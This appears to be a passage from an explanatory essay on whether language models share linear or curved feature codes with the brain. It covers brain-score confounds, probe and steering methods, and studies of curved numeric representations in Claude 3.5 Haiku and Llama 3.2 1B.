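| Recordings | Share of GPT-2 XL's explained variance that simple features also explain | Places where adding GPT-2 XL improved prediction |
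|---|---|---|
| Scans, reading short passages | over 85% | 3.4% of voxels |
| Electrodes, reading sentences | over 80% | 4.7% of electrodes |
| Scans, listening to stories | nearly 100% | no regions |

Position and word rate accounted for more than 98 per cent of what an untrained GPT-2 XL explained. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi and Hadidi, 2024) had already traced the brain scores of untrained models to sentence length and position. The link between next-word prediction and brain score also disappeared among models that take context into account.

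These results are strong evidence against the 2021 conclusions but weaker evidence against brain scores in general. The three datasets had only ten, five and five participants, and noisy data can disadvantage large models relative to simple ones. Position may also reflect something linguistic, since activity in the electrode recordings rises over the course of a sentence as its meaning builds up. Hadidi and colleagues note that studies with longer stories and more data often find that models that are better at predicting the next word have higher brain scores.

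Paris and Finn avoided random splits by testing on separate blocks of words or separate stories, but simple features may still contribute to their compact space. Sentence position and the loudness of the speech were both easier to read from the brain-predictive directions than from the same number of principal components. The models received only a transcript, so loudness was probably readable because it varies with properties of the words. An untrained GPT-2 also predicted up to about 317,000 voxels above chance across the eight people scanned, compared with 343,000 for the trained version. The gap was wider in the podcast recordings, where the untrained model predicted 350 electrodes above chance and the trained model 541. Above-chance prediction alone is therefore little evidence that a model has learned language, though these counts do not measure how accurate the predictions were.

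Early studies found similar prediction scores in both hemispheres, which raises the same kind of doubt because language depends mainly on the left in most people. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs’ Representations*, which points out this symmetry, links the later appearance of a left-right difference to the models' growing command of grammar and other formal aspects of language.

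Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set the strictest standard. A model had to beat severe controls, reproduce the pattern of matches across the brain, lose accuracy selectively when Jia removed a proposed mechanism from its features, and approach the agreement between brain recordings. None of the 146 combined comparisons passed. But one person's podcast recordings also failed the test of patterns across the brain when Jia used them as the model for another person's. A language model's failure on that test is therefore weak evidence about whether it is organised like a brain, at least for those recordings.

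### Do the directions match?

Even a perfect brain score, free of confounds, would not show whether the two systems use the same directions. Suppose a brain has two neurons, one responding to shape and one to colour, each taking the values 1 and −1. The table compares three invented models with this brain, assuming no noise. The distance column gives the correlation between the distances between stimuli in the brain and those in the model, as in representational similarity analysis. Unit matching pairs each neuron with one model unit, and the table gives the average absolute correlation across pairs.

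| The model's two units | Linear prediction | Distances | Unit matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| shape; colour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (shape + colour)/√2; (shape − colour)/√2 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 × shape; colour | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

Linear prediction is perfect for all three models because the weights can undo any rotation or stretching. Distances show that shape dominates the third model. Rotating the axes does not change distances, so only unit matching distinguishes the second model, in which every unit mixes shape and colour.

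A linear map can also predict brain activity well when the model and the brain generalise differently. Suppose a model has four units, one each for red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares. Adding the two square units and subtracting the two circle units predicts the brain's shape neuron exactly, even for new pictures of the four kinds. Changing a circle to a square shifts the brain's activity in the same direction for both colours, but the two shifts in the model are at right angles. The accurate prediction shows that shape is linearly accessible in the model, but not that the model has a constant direction for shape.

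In 2024 Meenakshi Khosla and colleagues tested whether individual axes matter or only the overall geometry. An axis here is the activity of one neuron, voxel or unit, and two systems share an axis when both contain a unit with the same tuning. If only the geometry mattered, randomly rotating a system's axes would not reduce its match with other systems of the same kind. Khosla and colleagues found that brains consistently favoured certain axes, as did image and sound networks, and that the networks' axes aligned with those in visual and auditory cortex. Scores sensitive to axes also distinguished competing models better than scores that ignored them.

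They also showed that favouring certain axes can reduce the wiring that later stages need. A downstream cell that needs only shape can take input from one shape neuron, whereas in the second model it would need input from both units. Shared axes are stronger evidence of similar organisation than a good linear map, but this evidence concerns vision and hearing, and it does not show that individual units in language models match neurons that process language. When the recordings come from brain scans, the axes also describe voxels rather than single neurons, and a voxel can have a consistent preference because similar cells cluster there, whatever the tuning of each cell.

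## Should the brain evidence lead us to expect linear concepts in language models?

Direct comparisons have not shown that language models and the brain's language areas share coding directions. But if both systems face the same constraints, and brains meet them with linear codes, training may have produced linear codes in language models too.

### Why the two might agree

One of the argument's three premises is that both systems read their inputs through weighted sums. A neuron can plausibly compute a thresholded weighted sum in one step. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the numbers it receives. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, quote a well-known statement of the consequence, which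 is that if a network represents a feature as a direction, a unit in the next layer can pick that feature out in a single step. Any other format takes extra layers to read, so training should favour formats that the next layer can read at once.

Both systems also have to generalise. A language model constantly receives sentences that were not in its training text. If making a noun plural shifted the model's activity in an unrelated direction for every noun, later layers would need separate weights for each noun. With a shared direction, one set of weights also works for nouns whose plurals were rare in the training text.

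The last premise is that researchers have found similar geometry in brains and artificial networks. In monkeys, decoders for a hidden rule transferred to new conditions, and artificial networks trained on several tasks developed the same property. In the language model Gemma 4 E2B, a decoder for translation directions transferred to new words.

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical argument that applies to both brains and artificial networks. They suppose that hidden variables z, such as which objects are in a scene, generate an image or text x, and that a network turns x into activity y. Both steps are nonlinear. But if the combined step from z to y loses no information, and the network's task depends on every variable in z, then training a classifier to its optimum makes the combined step linear. Each variable then adds its own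 fixed vector to the activity.

In one test of an image network, the sum of its responses to a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball closely matched its response to a picture of both. The same held for photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together, and for ten further examples. Adding the raw pixels did not produce a similar match. This was a small test on one kind of network, and it used images rather than language.

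The theorem is more general, but its assumptions are strong. Klindt and colleagues expect the world to contain far more variables than a network has units, and a linear map into fewer dimensions loses information unless only a few variables are active at once. The theorem also makes activity linear in z but doesn't specify what z contains, so even the head-direction ring satisfies it if z contains the cosine and sine of the heading.

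### Why they might differ

Some of the brain evidence is weaker than it looks, because experimenters who look for a linear code in high-dimensional activity usually find one. The stronger evidence comes from decoders that still work in conditions they weren't trained on, but it covers only a few variables, such as the three two-valued ones in the task that Bernardi and colleagues' monkeys had learned. Language models handle far more concepts, many of which have more than two values and interact with one another.

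Long training on a narrow task may also produce a tidier code than ordinary experience does. But training on several tasks at once encouraged transferable codes in Johnston and Fusi's networks. Predicting the next word of any text plausibly amounts to a great many tasks, so training a language model could encourage such codes too.

Brains also provide counterexamples to fixed, linear codes. The preferred axes of face cells reverse within a fifth of a second, and the codes for heading and position are curved. If we expect language models to resemble brains, we should therefore expect some ring-shaped codes and some axes that change with context, along with straight directions.

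The constraints on the two systems also differ. Neurons are noisy, which favors concentrating the signal for important variables in a few strong directions. A language model gives the same activations each time it processes the same text, so its later layers could use much fainter signals. But a trained model's weights also stay fixed, which favors linear concepts because a later layer can rely indefinitely on one exact direction. In the brain, an area that reads from a population whose code drifts has to keep adjusting.

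Finally, language models seem to store many more features than they have units, an arrangement called superposition. The features' directions therefore can't all be perpendicular, so reading one feature also picks up traces of the others that are present. This interference resembles noise for a later layer, which makes the difference from brains smaller than it first appears.

### How much should a successful decoder change our minds?

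This example uses invented numbers to compare the two kinds of brain evidence. It starts from even odds that a brain area uses shared directions, meaning that a change in some variable shifts the area's activity the same way in different situations.

Suppose an ordinary decoder, tested on held-out trials of familiar conditions, succeeds with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. A success raises the probability of the claim from 50 per cent to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.8), or about 54 per cent.

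Now suppose a decoder is tested on conditions left out of its training. If the claim is true, the decoder succeeds with probability 0.7, since noise or a misplaced cut-off could make it fail even with shared directions. If the claim is false, it succeeds only when the directions happen to line up, which has probability 0.2. A success raises the probability of the claim from 50 per cent to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2), or 78 per cent.

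Repeated decoding successes are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because one high-dimensional code could explain them all. Ten successes would raise the probability of linear concepts in language models to 85 per cent if each were independent evidence.

The step from brains to language models weakens the evidence further. Suppose language models have a 70 per cent chance of using shared directions if the brain area does, and a 50 per cent chance if it does not. Before any experiment, the chance for language models is 60 per cent. The successful transfer in the brain raises it to 66 per cent, and the ordinary decoding success raises it to 61 per cent. Different numbers would change these results, but brain evidence can have only a modest effect as long as the answer for brains only partly determines the answer for models. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing language models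 directly.

### Readable and additive features

The result of such tests depends on what "linear" means. Lewis Smith, who works on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues in his personal essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* that people often state the linear representation hypothesis vaguely and that some versions of it are more plausible than others. He argues against the strong version, in which directions account for everything a network represents. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that he should have been more confident and that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". The evidence from brains also gives little support to the strong version.

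Decodability has the best support. It follows from the first premise for any information that the next layer uses directly, and linear probes have read a wide range of features from networks, including the sentiment of a text and the state of a board game. But Garg and colleagues show that it is a separate requirement from additive encoding. In their terms, a layer *represents* features linearly if its activity is

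f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m,

where zᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is its representation vector. The features are linearly *accessible* if each also has a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ·f is close to zᵢ.

A single unit can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose that three features add 1, 2 and 3 to the unit's activity, and that at most one is present at a time. The encoding is additive, and each feature always causes the same shift. A rule that checks the exact value can identify the feature, but no weighted sum with a cut-off can detect the feature that adds 2, because its value lies between the other two.

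The number of units a layer needs depends on how later stages recover its features. Suppose a layer stores m features, of which at most k are present in any text. If later stages can use any method to recover them, a number of units proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. Garg and colleagues prove that linear probes require a number of units at least proportional to (k²/log k) log(m/k), and that a number proportional to k² log m is enough.

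If the unknown constants are 1 and there are a million features, with ten present at once, the first formula gives about 115 units and the lower limit for linear probes is about 500. With twenty present, the figures are about 220 and 1,450. The real constants depend on how much error the probes may make, so only the growth in these figures is meaningful. Adding a bias and an activation function to the probes does not help much.

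The number of features can grow exponentially with the number of units, even with linear probes, which is encouraging for the linear representation hypothesis. However, this capacity falls quickly as k, the number of features a text involves at once, increases. The limit is for the worst case, where every probe must work on every combination of k features. A real model could do well with fewer units by tolerating errors on combinations that rarely occur.

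This problem hardly arises in the animal experiments, which decoded a few variables from hundreds of neurons. Their success therefore provides little evidence about whether a language model can keep a million features linearly readable.

Additive encoding has mixed support in brains. Face cells encode features nearly additively for a given kind of picture and time window, but many prefrontal cells respond to combinations. Language also needs combinations. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* points out that a plain sum of concept vectors cannot distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1, because both contain the same three numbers. A plain sum of word vectors likewise cannot distinguish "The actor will see the chef" from "The chef will see the actor", because both contain the same words.

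The paper proposes giving each item a vector f and each position or grammatical role a vector r. The network multiplies every entry of f by every entry of r to get a table of products, written f ⊗ r, and adds up the tables for all the pairs. The first sentence becomes f_actor ⊗ r_subject + f_see ⊗ r_verb + f_chef ⊗ r_object. This code is a sum, but each term represents an item combined with its position or role.

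Researchers fitted this formula to the activity of three language models at the full stop of such sentences, and it explained more than 60 per cent of the variance in each. It explained more than 90 per cent for three models trained to represent whole sentences. All the sentences had the same simple form, so the fit may be worse for ordinary text. The result suggests that language models can encode features additively if each word-role pair counts as a feature, just as a concept cell's firing is additive if each person counts as a feature.

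### Constant shifts and curved codes

The filler-and-role formula also predicts that a concept can have a constant direction within a role but not across roles. Replacing "actor" with "chef" as the subject changes the activity by (f_chef − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject, whatever the verb and object are. In one sentence-embedding model, shifts of this kind had an average cosine of 0.89 with one another. Making the same replacement in the object position changes the activity by (f_chef − f_actor) ⊗ r_object. Before any further mixing of the units, the cosine between the subject shift and the object shift equals the cosine between r_subject and r_object. If the role vectors are perpendicular, a probe that detects a chef as the subject will not detect one as the object.

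Evidence from trained networks suggests that alignment is a matter of degree. Formal versions of the linear representation hypothesis require a cosine of 1 between the shifts for a concept, and earlier theories predicted that training would eventually produce it. Yang and colleagues report that real networks seldom reach that value. In a network trained on pictures of three-dimensional shapes, alignment rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. The translation shifts in Gemma 4 E2B were also far from parallel.

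Some variables in language models are not represented along a single direction. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not a character count, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains. A linear probe on the activity after an early layer predicted this count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect.

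Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activity for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, not the single direction an experimenter might infer, and capturing 95 per cent of their variance took six dimensions. They also found ten features that were each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, with wider ranges at higher counts. They compare these features to place cells on a track, though they say the analogy with brains is imperfect.

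On a straight line, neighbouring character counts would have to be far enough apart to distinguish, so the activity for 150 characters would have to be far larger than for one. The network also rescales its activity before each layer, which would partly remove such differences in size. A curve avoids both problems because it can keep every count at a similar distance from the origin.

A curve also makes counts easier to compare. To tell whether a line is nearly full, the model compares the current character count i with the line width k, which it works out from earlier lines. It does this with attention heads, which match each token against earlier ones by multiplying weighted sums of their activity. If each quantity were stored as a single number, the match would be i × k. With a width of 50, that product is 2,250 at 45 characters and 3,000 at 60, so it keeps growing and doesn't mark the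 end of the line.

Suppose instead that the counts lie on a circle, one degree apart. The match is then the cosine of the angle between the two points, and it peaks when i equals k. Rotating one point by five degrees moves the peak to five characters before the limit. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do something like this on the real curve. Several heads use different offsets and together give a precise estimate of the space remaining.

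Near the end of the computation, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular sets of directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. On real text, a boundary taken from the average activities ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen non-break 91 per cent of the time. This progression from a curved early code to a linearly readable decision resembles how the ventral stream untangles representations of objects.

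Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found curves for a more abstract quantity. They gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model, lists of numbers drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next number matched the distribution. They then varied the distribution's mean from 300 to 700. Linear probes identified which of nine means the model had inferred, with 87 per cent accuracy in the first layer and 99 per cent in the last.

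The average activities for the nine means lay on a curve. A probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from one of 350 was less accurate on other neighbouring pairs, especially those farther away. Some of this decline could occur even if the averages lay on a straight line, because a fixed boundary between 300 and 350 leaves 400 and 450 on the same side. The shape of the averages is therefore better evidence of curvature than the probe's decline in accuracy.

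Sarfati and colleagues also found that this model does not encode the mean and the spread additively. They traced one curve for changes in the mean and another for changes in the spread, then added the two displacements to predict the activity for new combinations. The predictions did not match the real activity, so the two quantities interact.

An independent reproduction in 2026 found the same curves, and its probes were also highly accurate but transferred only locally. The additive prediction worked near the starting combination and got worse further away. Sarfati and colleagues had reported that they could closely estimate the probe for one mean from the probes for its neighbours, but the reproduction's estimates were much less similar to the real probes, even with the original team's code. The original paper also reported that the probes spanned fewer dimensions in the last layer. That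 change disappeared when the reproduction fitted the probes with a different algorithm, so it is at least partly due to the fitting method.

Both examples of curved codes concern numbers, which have a natural order. Sarfati and colleagues say that extending their results to ordinary language remains an open problem. Curvature cannot appear in a concept with only two values, so these examples don't rule out constant shifts for such concepts.

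### Does the model use the direction?

Animal experiments rarely settle whether a brain circuit uses a decoded direction, because the tools are crude and the brain can compensate. In a language model, an experimenter can record every unit, set any of them to an exact value and rerun the same text with nothing else changed. For very small changes in activity, the experimenter can also calculate the direction that affects the output most by differentiating the output with respect to the activity.

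Gurnee and colleagues used this precision to test the six-dimensional code for line length. Removing the directions that carried most of the variation in the character count greatly impaired the model's predictions when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. As a control, they removed random directions. In another test, the text had a line limit of 50 characters and the current line held 42, too many for "aluminum" to fit. They replaced the part of the activity that represented the count with its average for other counts, and this changed whether the model predicted a line break.

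Interventions in language models can still push activity into unnatural states. Sarfati and colleagues tried to move a model's inferred mean from 300 to 500 with a common steering method, adding half the difference between the average activities for 300 and 700. The predicted mean did reach 500, but the predictions became much more spread out than those for a real list of numbers with that mean. The average activities for different means lie on a curve, and a straight path between two points on it leaves the curve, as on the head-direction ring. Steering along the curve moved the mean and largely preserved the spread.

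Even when a code is perfectly additive, the choice of direction matters. Garg and colleagues illustrate the difference between representation and probe vectors with two features, "cat" and "happy". To use invented numbers, suppose that "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activity of two units and "happy" adds (1, 1). The probe for "cat" is (1, −1), which ignores "happy", and the probe for "happy" is (0, 1), which ignores "cat". Adding the "cat" representation vector, (1, 0), to the activity raises the reading for "cat" by 1 and leaves "happy" unchanged. Adding the "cat" probe vector, (1, −1), raises the reading for "cat" by 2 but lowers the one for "happy" by 1. An experimenter who steers with probe weights can therefore change a second concept by accident.

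Language models provide better evidence than brains about whether a system uses a linear signal, but each result applies only to the direction, model and kind of text tested. The brain evidence gives little reason to expect a particular result, because brains contain both signals that matter to behaviour and clear signals that animals can do without.

### What neuroscience offers to probing

Neuroscientists used decoders for years before machine-learning researchers adopted them as probes. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky drew on that experience in *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021), when the value of probes was in dispute. They argue that researchers should state what they want to learn before deciding whether to decode features from activity or predict activity from features, and how flexible the probe should be.

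| Research question | Suitable model | How flexible it should be |
|---|---|---|
| Can anything predict the feature from the activity? | Decoder | No limit |
| Which of two sets of features better describes the activity? | Encoding model | No strict limit, but the feature sets must be comparable |
| Which activity should an experimenter change? | Either | No strict limit |
| Could the next stage use the feature? | Decoder | Matched to what the next stage can compute |
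| How does the network arrange the features? | Either | Simple, because its form is the hypothesis |

A flexible probe can detect a feature in a network's earliest layers, before the network has done the processing that makes the feature usable. A flexible decoder applied to the retina has the same problem.

Restricting probes to weighted sums does not fully solve this problem. Ivanova and colleagues call linear readout a reasonable stand-in for what later stages can use, but note that most transformations between layers are nonlinear. They also cite an experiment in which probes decoded a property that the experimenters had inserted at random into half of the inputs.

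Changing the activity tests more directly whether the information is used, though it does not show where the processing happens. For example, Ivanova and colleagues note that removing information about parts of speech from an early layer would hurt a model's performance even if the model used that information only several layers later. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) continues the effort to apply frameworks and methods from neuroscience to artificial networks.

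Neuroscientists' later work on transfer and geometry suggests stricter tests than a random split of the data. To test whether a language model has a direction for true statements, a researcher could fit a probe to statements about cities and see whether it also works on statements about chemistry. The test set should include negated sentences, because the probe might have learned to detect the word "not" instead of falsehood. Comparing the accuracy for truth with the accuracy for arbitrary groupings of the same topics would show whether truth is special or any grouping can be decoded. For a variable with more than two values, such as certainty, the researcher should also check whether the middle values lie between the extremes.

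None of these tests helps if the researcher looks for the wrong variable. Gurnee and colleagues began their study of line breaks with one-dimensional linear probes and made little progress, even though a linear probe had a high R². They had not separated the current count from the line width, and they did not expect the model to represent the width only at the line breaks. They found the right variables with sparse features, which an algorithm extracts from a model's activity without labels, but the features' roles became clear only after tests on specially constructed text.
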